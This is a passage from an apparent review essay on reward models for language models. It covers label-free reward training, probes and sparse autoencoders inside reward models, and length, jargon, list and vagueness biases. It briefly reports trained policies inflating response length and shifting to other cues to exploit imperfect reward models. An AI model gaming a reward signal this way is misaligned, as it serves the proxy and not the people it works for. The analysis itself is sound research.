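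In the caption-scoring heads of Li and colleagues, which score full-length text, the sign of the weight on length depended on the pretrained model. The heads on the 2-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models had weights of opposite sign, even though the captions were altered by the same method for both. The data contained only a weak length contrast, since the altered captions were as long as the originals in two thirds of the pairs and about 5% shorter in the rest.

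### Reward models trained without human preferences

A base model may bring a usable representation of quality as well as unintended preferences, and even crude pairs might be enough to select it. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs that no person had judged. They cut mathematical web pages into passages of 1,536 tokens, using the first 512 as the prompt and the remaining 1,024 as the chosen response. The rejected responses were continuations of other passages in the same batch. They used the usual Bradley-Terry loss with an added penalty on large scores.

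Training on only 11 million tokens of this mathematical text raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B by up to 16.1 points on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and by 7.7 points on average. It also raised accuracy on safety pairs by 5.4 points. Learning to tell one mathematical continuation from another seems unlikely to teach a network which requests to refuse, so the safety gain fits better with the idea that the base model already made that distinction and training connected it to the score. Absolute accuracy was still modest. The 3B model reached 36.2% on RewardBench 2, and the best model, built on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, reached 57.0%.

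The choice of contrasts still mattered. When Fan and colleagues cut the text only at sentence boundaries, the average gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They attribute the drop to easier comparisons, because the sentence-aware method filled each batch with passages from unrelated pages. Unrestricted cutting kept neighbouring passages in the same batch, so the model had to tell the true continuation from others on the same subject.

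They then used the reward model built on Qwen to train two Llama policies on mathematics problems. As a control, they repeated the training with the same network but an untrained, random reward head. Skywork-V2 consists of two strong public reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

| Source of reward | MATH, 3B policy | GSM8K, 3B policy | MATH, 8B policy | GSM8K, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
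| None (before training) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Untrained reward head | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Web-text reward model | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |

The trained reward model beat the random head every time, but by only 0.7 to 2.1 points. On MATH, the smaller policy gained 15.2 points with the trained reward model and 13.1 with the random head, so most of that gain can't be evidence of anything the reward model learned. Fan and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that the learned reward drives the improvement, but the benchmark results support that conclusion better.

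Li and colleagues, whose training pairs also needed no human preference labels, give a more direct comparison. With 15,000 training pairs, a head on a frozen base model scored 3 to 5 points higher when trained on their altered captions than when trained on a curated set of preference pairs. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, the head beat GPT-4o, used as a judge, by 6.6 points on one benchmark. They did use a labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the network the head reads, and in one model the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer. Standard reward models read the last layer, so they may miss quality information that the base model represents more clearly in an earlier one.

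Training on crude pairs can also make a reward model rely on the wrong features. Li and colleagues trained a head only to prefer an image's own caption to another image's caption. It reached 99% accuracy on that task but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained base model, because it amplified a shortcut based on length and style.

### Letting the base model label the pairs

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model supply the labels itself. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and then adds and revises labels one at a time to raise the score

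$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - I$$

The first term is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the other labels, which happens when all the labels follow one concept the model already has. The term $I$ is the number of contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

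On paired replies judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, Llama 3 70B agreed with the majority of four human labellers 68.0% of the time when trained on its own labels and 65.5% when trained on labels from single human annotators. Wen and colleagues then had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with a reward model built on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which may share some of the base model's biases.

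The labels worked better than randomly corrupted true labels with the same accuracy, so tolerance for noise doesn't fully explain the method's success. The method did need a prompt that named the concept, in this case by asking which output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". To find the limit, the researchers built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. A base model can supply a familiar standard, but labelled contrasts are still the way to communicate a private one.

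When several concepts fit the data, a pretrained model's familiarity with one of them can lead to the wrong one being selected. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which political statements were factually correct. Most methods without labels sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On comments from news sites, they tended to find toxicity whichever property the prompt named. The study did not test Wen and colleagues' exact algorithm, but it included a similar one that needs less computation and that earlier work had found about as accurate. Training on easy labelled examples did not work reliably either, even when combined with the unsupervised methods. Selecting a concept from a base model therefore requires contrasts that rule out the more prominent alternatives.

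### Probability as a reward

A more radical proposal drops reward training altogether. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that every language model already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. They treat the authors of the training text as experts who write, with some randomness, to maximise an unknown reward, and work backwards from the text to that reward. For a whole response it comes out as

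$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model, $\alpha$ a constant and $V(x)$ an amount that depends only on the prompt. They report that this reward outperforms prompting a language model to act as judge, and can surpass reward models trained on human labels.

Since $V(x)$ cancels between responses to the same prompt, the endogenous reward ranks whole responses by their probability under the model. This would measure quality if people on the web pursued the value in question near-optimally when they wrote, which is a strong assumption. A theorem in the paper bounds the error in predicted preferences by $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the model's worst error in log-probability. With $\alpha = 1$, 500 tokens and a worst error of 0.01, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because two preference probabilities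 can never differ by more than 1.

Probability also makes a poor target for optimisation. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, point out that the policy with the highest expected log-probability at each step always picks the most likely token. Training writing models on this reward brought some improvement, but the text drifted towards stock phrases, a problem they call triviality bias. To correct it, they add the log-ratio between a model tuned on good writing and the same model before tuning, with less weight on tokens that are already very likely. On one test of open-ended answers, the tuned model scored 73.7, compared with 79.0 after training with the plain reward and 81.1 with the corrected one. The added term compares two models, so even here a contrast with ordinary text helps to separate good writing from likely writing.

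Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, fitted a linear probe to the hidden representation of a language model that had no reward training. The probe identified the preferred reply in about 61% of new pairs, and a nonlinear reader did so in about 65%. An earlier version of the paper had reported 95.2%. The representation therefore held some information about human preference before reward training, but in this model the signal was weak.

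### Which answer inheritance supports

These results count against the view that reward models learn only the contrasts in their data. No labeller taught the Llama-based models to favour freedom, and the mathematical web pages contained no examples of safe refusals. The results also match the third position's prediction that different base models trained on identical pairs would give different scores.

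Inheritance from the pretrained model gives only mixed support to the view that a reward model learns the target value. It explains how a reward model trained on a few thousand pairs, or on none labelled by people, can agree with human judgements across many subjects. But the target value is a single function, and if it ranks "love" and "freedom" in a definite order, two reward models that rank them in opposite orders can't both represent it. Training on more pairs brought the Llama-based and Gemma-based models closer together, as it should if reward models learn the target value, but the Qwen-based model remained different. Even agreement between models wouldn't show that they had learned the target value, because they could converge on a bias that the labellers share.

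The target-value view is most plausible when the base model already has a prominent concept of the target quality and the training pairs distinguish that quality from others that could explain the same preferences. Even then, the score may capture only part of the concept. On a multimodal benchmark, Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter base model was right 64.6% of the time when they prompted it to compare responses in words, while their linear head on the same frozen network was right 59.9% of the time.

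## What can be read from inside a reward model

A base model that represents harm or helpfulness will probably still represent them after reward training, whether or not the reward score depends on them. Anyone who looks inside a reward model therefore has to distinguish the information it contains from the information that affects its scores.

### What a probe measures

To fit a probe, researchers run labelled responses through the reward model with its weights fixed, record each hidden representation $h$, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from $h$. A linear probe for harm learns a direction $p$ and classifies a response as harmful if $p \cdot h$ is above a learned threshold. If the probe does much better on new responses than always guessing the most common label, a flat boundary in the representation space roughly separates harmful responses from harmless ones. This accuracy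 doesn't show that the reward model uses $p$, a distinction that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also makes.

One control is to fit the same probe to the base model before reward training. If the accuracy is equally high there, reward training did not create the distinction. Another control is to delete the direction and see whether the scores change. With $p$ scaled to length 1, deletion replaces $h$ with $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$, which changes the score by

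$$\Delta r = -(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

where $w$ is the reward head's weight vector. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses deletion of this kind against biases such as those for length and hedging. But a changed score doesn't settle the matter. If the accurate responses in the probe's training set are also the more formal ones, $p$ will mix accuracy with formality, and deleting it could change the score only because the model rewards formality.

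Linear probes also can't show whether a model represents preference as a property of each reply or only as a comparison between two. A probe fitted to the difference between two replies computes $p \cdot (h^+ - h^-)$, which equals $p \cdot h^+ - p \cdot h^-$, so it also scores each reply separately. On the language model that Kirin studied, a probe trained on differences was only 0.7 points more accurate than one trained on single replies. Kirin then compared two nonlinear networks. The network that took both replies as input together outperformed the one that scored them separately by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so the question remains open.

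Kirin's withdrawn figure of 95.2% came from a test that always showed the preferred reply first. In about three quarters of pairs, the trained evaluator favoured whichever reply came first. Any test on pairs could have this flaw, and averaging over both orders removes the bias.

### Probing for six qualities

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built MRMBench, a benchmark that tests reward models with probes instead of preference pairs. It covers harmlessness, using labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, and helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using labels from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. For each quality, they trained a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses and tested it on about 1,000. The table gives results for the easier version of the benchmark, which has two classes per quality. GPM is a public reward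 model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first column of figures is calculated from the published class counts.

| Quality | Commonest label's share of training data | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53.1% | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 58.2% | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 60.4% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | 68.2% | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | 86.6% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
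| Verbosity | 75.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Average | 67.0% | 75.2% | 79.6% |

Probe accuracy is far above the share of the most common label only for harmlessness. The test sets may also be more imbalanced than the training sets. In the main results, five reward models score exactly 90.9% for complexity and three score exactly 82.2% for verbosity, as they would if their probes gave every test response the same label. GPM's average falls to 67.0% on the harder, three-class version.

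Llama 3.1 8B Instruct appears to be the control, without reward training. If so, most of the readable information was there before reward training, which added 10.5 points for harmlessness and between 2.0 and 4.8 for each of the other qualities. But Huo and colleagues also describe their baselines as models trained on preference data, so the comparison may be between two reward models.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes a clearer comparison, between reward models trained by different methods on a weaker model's labels. The same linear probe, fitted to reliable labels, was more accurate on one model than on another, by 4.1 points on pairs from the training source, 4.9 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 0.9 points on UltraFeedback. The training method therefore affects how much information about preference a probe can recover. But this probe predicts overall preference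 and can't separate refusal from verbosity or any other quality.

Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how well a reward model trains a policy. They trained ten reward models from two Llama models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and used each to train the same policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. For every quality, probe accuracy on the harder version correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8. The correlation with overall win rate was 0.89 for probe accuracy and 0.34 for accuracy on RewardBench. Probing may therefore help in choosing a reward model. But the ten models differ in size and amount of training data, and more of either could improve both the representation and the score, so the correlation doesn't show that the score depends on the information the probe detects.

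In a further experiment, they calculated the average representation of each class and measured how far a new response lay from these averages. They interpret a short distance from a class's average as a sign that the score relies on the quality that class represents. But the distance is calculated without the reward head, so a response could be far away in a direction that doesn't affect its score. Still, when the researchers left out responses far from every average during PPO, the policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they left out the same number at random. A simpler explanation for this improvement is that the responses far from every average were unlike the labelled ones, and any reward model is less reliable on such responses.

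### Tracing the score through the network

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Every block adds its output to a running total, and the reward head computes the score from the final total. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per block, plus contributions from the input and the constant $b$. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this split to two public 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. In both models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

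Nadaf also replaced each block's output for the preferred response with its output for the other response and measured the change in score. The blocks' contributions did not predict these changes, with a rank correlation that averaged −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block contributed most, at 5.6 points, but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing the first one changed the score by 30.3 points. Early blocks still carry much of the information about which words are in the text, so replacing one may amount to replacing part of the response. Nadaf used only one pair per quality for each model, which is enough to show that the two measures can disagree but not how often they do.

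Nadaf also derived directions for six concepts from contrasting texts and added them to Skywork-Reward's activations. Adding one unit of "agreement" raised the score by 1.00, and one unit of "verbosity" raised it by 0.91. All six effects were about 2.9 times the cosine between the concept's direction and $w$. Because the head is linear, adding directions of equal length just before it would produce this pattern automatically. The intervention may therefore add little evidence that the score depends on these concepts beyond what the cosines already provide.

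The directions' names are also doubtful. "Confidence" and "hedging" should be near opposites, yet each raised the score by more than 0.7. When Nadaf directly compared confident wording with less confident wording, Skywork-Reward scored the less confident wording higher, although that test had only two pairs.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers have thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a representation as a combination of many possible features, of which only a few are active at once:

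$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_0)\big), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_0$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The activity of feature $i$ is $z_i$, its direction is $d_i$, and $b_0$ is a learned offset. Training minimizes the difference between the reconstruction $\hat h$ and $h$. People or a language model then name a feature after reading the texts on which it is most active. If $h$ comes from the last layer, feature $i$ adds about $z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the score.

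Early experiments used a reward model of about 7 billion parameters and pairs from HH-RLHF. One feature was active when a response said "I don't know", and deleting it raised the score of one such response from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and web addresses lowered scores. The contrasts in the data are a likely source of the web address effect, since 940 training pairs in HH-RLHF have a secure web address only in the rejected response and 199 only in the chosen one. Deleting these features, even several at once, never accounted for the whole difference in score. The features came from the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, so they may not be typical.

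Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs, then fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features. They ranked the features by

$$s_i = \frac{a_i^+ - a_i^-}{a_i^+ + a_i^- + C}$$

where $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the feature's total activity on chosen and rejected responses, and $C$ is a constant that keeps rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32. Its ratings matched people's exactly for over 80% of a random sample of features.

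The ranking measures a contrast in the data and does not use the reward head, so a feature that differs between chosen and rejected responses would rank highly even if it had no effect on the reward. Shi and colleagues tested the features indirectly, by altering the training pairs that the features singled out and training new reward models. This changed accuracy on safety but largely preserved accuracy on chat, so the features do identify pairs from which reward models learn about safety. The features' names can also be misleading. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harm, but the feature's score of 0.59 means that it was more active in the chosen responses. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals that mention it.

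Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model in which each feature's weight in the score is visible. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to the middle layer of Llama 3 using general web text. They then froze its encoder, discarded the layers above it, and trained the layers below together with a reward head that takes the features as input. The weight was positive for a feature representing ethical considerations, for example, and negative for one representing harmful advice.

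Multiplying the weight of the feature most associated with safety raised scores for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed any others. An inactive feature contributes nothing to the score, so this mainly shows that the feature is active on the right responses. The pretrained features also appear to matter, since the model scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4% when a random layer of the same size replaced the autoencoder's encoder.

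Some of the rewarded features reflect the form of good answers rather than what makes them good. One with a positive weight is active on calculations and programming, and GPT-4o described it without mentioning whether the calculations are right. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found a similar problem in features from high-reward and low-reward reasoning, though not in a preference-trained reward model. Their features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 is perfect separation), compared with 0.01 for an autoencoder trained without the rewards. But they did so mostly by whether the solution was complete.

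A feature's activity can also be a poor guide to its effect. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that in Anthropic's work on a language model, the effect of deleting a feature correlated much better with its estimated contribution than with its activity.

### Editing one attribute at a time

Researchers can also test what a reward model's score depends on from outside, by changing a response and seeing how the score changes. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, chose 15 attributes, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words and rewrote the higher-scoring response to make it worse, or the lower-scoring one to make it better. If the preference flips, the attribute probably mattered to that choice. The method found rewrites of both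 responses that flipped the preference for 69% of test pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and 80% from the helpfulness half. Two simpler ways of generating rewrites did so for at most 26% of pairs.

One study compared three small reward models, two of which shared an architecture but had different training data. Only one of the three had trained on the harmlessness data. On prompts from that data, it reacted most to rewrites of the preferred response that changed harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality or willingness to answer. Its ranking of the 15 attributes correlated at only 0.16 with that of the model sharing its architecture and 0.10 with that of the third model, while the other two models' rankings correlated at 0.68. This fits the idea that the contrasts in the training data determine which qualities affect the score.

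The rewrites also exposed faults. In an example about betting on dog fights, the model trained on harmlessness preferred a refusal to an answer, but it scored the refusal higher when it was rewritten to be disrespectful or to include false information. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models also preferred some disrespectful rewrites.

Whether a rewrite flips the preference depends on how close the two original scores were, so a model with small gaps can appear sensitive to everything. A rewrite may also change several attributes at once. For example, a more harmful version of a refusal usually answers the question as well. Explanations in words are less reliable if nobody tests them against the score. In one test in *RewardExplainer* (2026), an AI judge rates whether an explanation identifies a real difference between two responses and gets its direction right, so an explanation could get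 full marks for a difference that doesn't affect the reward model's score.

### Regressing scores on features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used no edits for their main measure. GPT-4 Turbo labelled all 160,800 pairs in their copy of HH-RLHF for 19 yes-or-no features: two intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 that a model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted

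$$r_{ij} = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k\, x_{ijk} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the score of response $j$ in pair $i$, and $x_{ijk}$ is 1 if that response has feature $k$. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two responses share, including the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_k$, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

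They compared a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and three other datasets with an earlier version trained only on the other three. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. These appear to be the same two models that Jiang and colleagues studied, so two quite different methods both indicate that sensitivity to harm came with the harmlessness data. But these coefficients only measure associations. If harmless responses share some trait outside the 19 features, such as a stock opening, the harmlessness coefficient could include that trait's effect.

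The later model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, down from 43% for the earlier model. Some of the remaining errors may come from incorrect labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those both ranked wrongly.

Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, the reward model agreed with human choices 71% of the time, three points lower than on the original data. Only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds of a new error rose by 13%.

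### Which studies used the controls

| Study | Comparison from before reward training | Test of whether the score depends on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | Unclear | None |
| Kirin | Studied only a model without reward training | None |
| Nadaf | None | Replaced blocks' outputs and added directions |
| Shi and colleagues | None | Indirect, by altering training pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues | A random layer instead of pretrained features | Changed a feature's weight |
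| Jiang and colleagues | None, but compared models with different training data | Edited the responses |
| Revel and colleagues | An earlier reward model, not the base model | Rewrote the tone of some responses |

None of these studies fitted one probe to both a base model and the reward model built from it, then deleted the probe's direction to see whether the scores changed. A lack of computing power is unlikely to be the reason, since Huo and colleagues trained a harmlessness probe on an 8-billion-parameter model in about 38 minutes on two graphics processors.

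## Length, style, hedging and authorship as learned cues

Reward models often give higher scores to responses that are longer, more confident or more heavily formatted, or that resemble a particular language model's writing. Such a bias supports the contrasts-only view if the model learned it from a feature that merely accompanied the better responses, but a bias that matches labellers' real tastes is compatible with every view of what reward models learn. Other biases may have little to do with the labels and could come from the base model, from the way training favours easy distinctions, or from a developer's attempt to correct an earlier bias.

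### Length in early preference training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to a question. In Stack, upvotes on technical forums decided which answer won. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one under instructions to be unhelpful. The researchers then trained a policy with PPO against each reward model, and responses grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

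To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted responses into 20-token bins by length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer responses.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain these results. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced longer text than the length formula did on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training on length therefore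 changed more than length, perhaps because the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, which left adding useful detail as the easiest way to write more. So the formula's success doesn't prove that the learned reward models measured only length.

The training pairs slightly favoured longer responses. To test whether this caused the reward model's length bias, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer response was preferred in half of those remaining at each length difference.

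| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Balancing the data on length removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and Stack, which is good evidence that the length contrast had caused it in those datasets. On Stack, the balanced reward model's accuracy was still well above chance. The policy trained with it wrote shorter responses than the standard policy, and the judges preferred them 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. RLCD's helpful responses may have differed from its unhelpful ones in features that correlate with length in new text, such as detail, and balancing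 on length would not remove those differences.

The size of the length imbalance in the data does not reliably predict the size of the bias. WebGPT had the weakest imbalance but the strongest correlation between length and reward. The reward model also predicted WebGPT's labels least accurately, so length may have dominated because the other differences were hard to learn. Training records for individual pairs are consistent with this explanation. Most score gaps stayed near zero, and when the model ranked a pair confidently, it usually scored the longer response higher, even when the label favored the shorter one.

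### When length carries information

A longer answer often contains more of what the user wanted, so a correlation between reward and length need not be an error. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of a response into desirability, which includes properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. With GPT-4 as the judge, length alone did not win comparisons. An answer repeated three times lost to the original more often than it won, as did an answer padded with loosely related detail. Answers written to be detailed won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often.

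This experiment concerns a prompted language model, and a trained reward model may behave differently. Hu and colleagues also measured information by conditional entropy, which is higher for less predictable text whether or not the text is useful. But the argument explains why some reward models might moderately favour length without being wrong. *PIKA* (2025) analysed 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each and found a correlation of 0.31 between reward and length. The longest response received the highest reward for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. These figures can't show whether those responses deserved the highest reward. That requires a test that changes an answer's length while keeping it correct.

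### Newer models that penalise verbosity

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues ran such a test on five public reward models. One dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a network that processes text but doesn't generate it. Three of the four more recent models belong to the Skywork-V2 family and share a training procedure but start from different base models. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

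The researchers collected a correct and an incorrect answer of similar length for each problem in a set of school mathematics problems. The correct answers averaged about 171 words and the incorrect ones about 184. A language model then expanded the correct answers to about 477 words without changing the results. A reward model without a length bias would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was short or verbose. The last column gives the accuracy on verbose answers after the researchers deleted a "length" direction from the hidden representation.

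| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, length direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model scored at chance when the answers were equally long, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for length, not an ability to judge mathematics. The four newer models were biased against length and lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can create the opposite bias. If so, the contrasts in the training data determined whether the models favored or penalized length.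 The explanation is plausible, particularly since all three Skywork models show the penalty despite having different base models, but nobody trained the same models on uncurated data for comparison.

The newer models' scores still correlated positively with length on RewardBench 2, at between 0.27 and 0.47. Among responses to the same general prompt, the correlation was slightly positive for the three Skywork models and slightly negative for AllenAI's. In the mathematics test, the models may be penalising padding, which labellers could reasonably dislike, but padding is a poor reason to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

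Deleting the length direction changed the newer models' accuracy on concise answers by less than one point and recovered much of the accuracy lost on verbose ones in three of the four. The gain for the Llama-based Skywork model was not statistically significant. Their representations therefore contained usable information about correctness that the length penalty had outweighed. This counts against the strictest contrasts-only view, in which the score tracks only surface cues.

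### Correcting scores after training

Another approach leaves the network alone and adjusts its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that the observed reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

They estimate $b$ by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of many responses plotted against length, then subtract it from the scores. The method requires no labels or further training and takes about 30 seconds to process 300,000 scores on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. Individual changes ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of 9.2.

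The method assumes that, on average, true quality does not depend on length. Where longer answers really are better, the curve includes some of that quality, and subtracting it removes a legitimate part of the reward. The gain on RewardBench shows that the assumption was useful for that mix of pairs, but not that the whole correlation was bias.

Pooling responses to different prompts causes a further problem, because comparison data do not give scores a common zero across prompts. Fein and colleagues found that the calibration reduced the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation was 0.10 before calibration and 0.116 after it. Deleting the length direction reduced this same-prompt correlation to about 0.04. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found in *Reward Bias Substitution*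 (2026) that optimisation pressure can move from length to another cue, so neither method guarantees better behaviour once a policy is trained.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they compared how often responses with that feature won in the training data to what people chose when only that feature changed.

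For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. They then had the exaggerated version rewritten back to a plain one, so that neither answer in the pair could win merely because a machine had polished it. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data. They also labelled the same features in 2,500 pairs from that data.

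The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the constructed pairs. The average conceals large differences between features:

- **Lists.** When exactly one response in a training pair used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. People also liked lists in the constructed pairs, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 13% of those pairs. This looks like a taste that the models learned from the labels.
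- **Jargon.** The response with jargon won 54.4% of the training pairs in which only one response had it. People liked jargon less in the constructed pairs, where little else changed, but the reward models strongly favoured it and disagreed with people more than half the time. Jargon probably accompanied something that labellers valued, such as expertise.
- **Vagueness.** The models again disagreed with people more than half the time. But vagueness had about the same correlation with the human choices in the training sample as in the constructed pairs, so the labels offer no obvious reason for the models to favour it. Vague answers cover many points, and the models may have been rewarding breadth.

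Jargon is the clearest case for the contrasts-only view, because isolating it weakened the preference in the training data but not in the reward models. Vagueness fits that view only if another contrast in the data served as a proxy for it. The published results average over all four models, which were trained on the same data, so the results can't show how much the base models contributed. The researchers also didn't measure what the base models favoured before reward training.

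In the constructed pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's. The difference in sign matters more, because it means that, on average, people were slightly less likely to choose responses with these features, while the model was more likely to choose them.

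They then tried to remove the biases by adding training pairs. Each new pair kept an original chosen response and replaced the rejected response with a GPT-4o rewrite that exaggerated one feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

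The increase for lists is unsurprising because people liked lists and the models already agreed with them, so training the models on pairs where lists lost moved them away from human preferences. The experiment shows that new contrasts can change these biases, but the original contrasts may not have created them, since extra training pairs could also weaken a preference inherited from the base model.

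### Hedging and answer position

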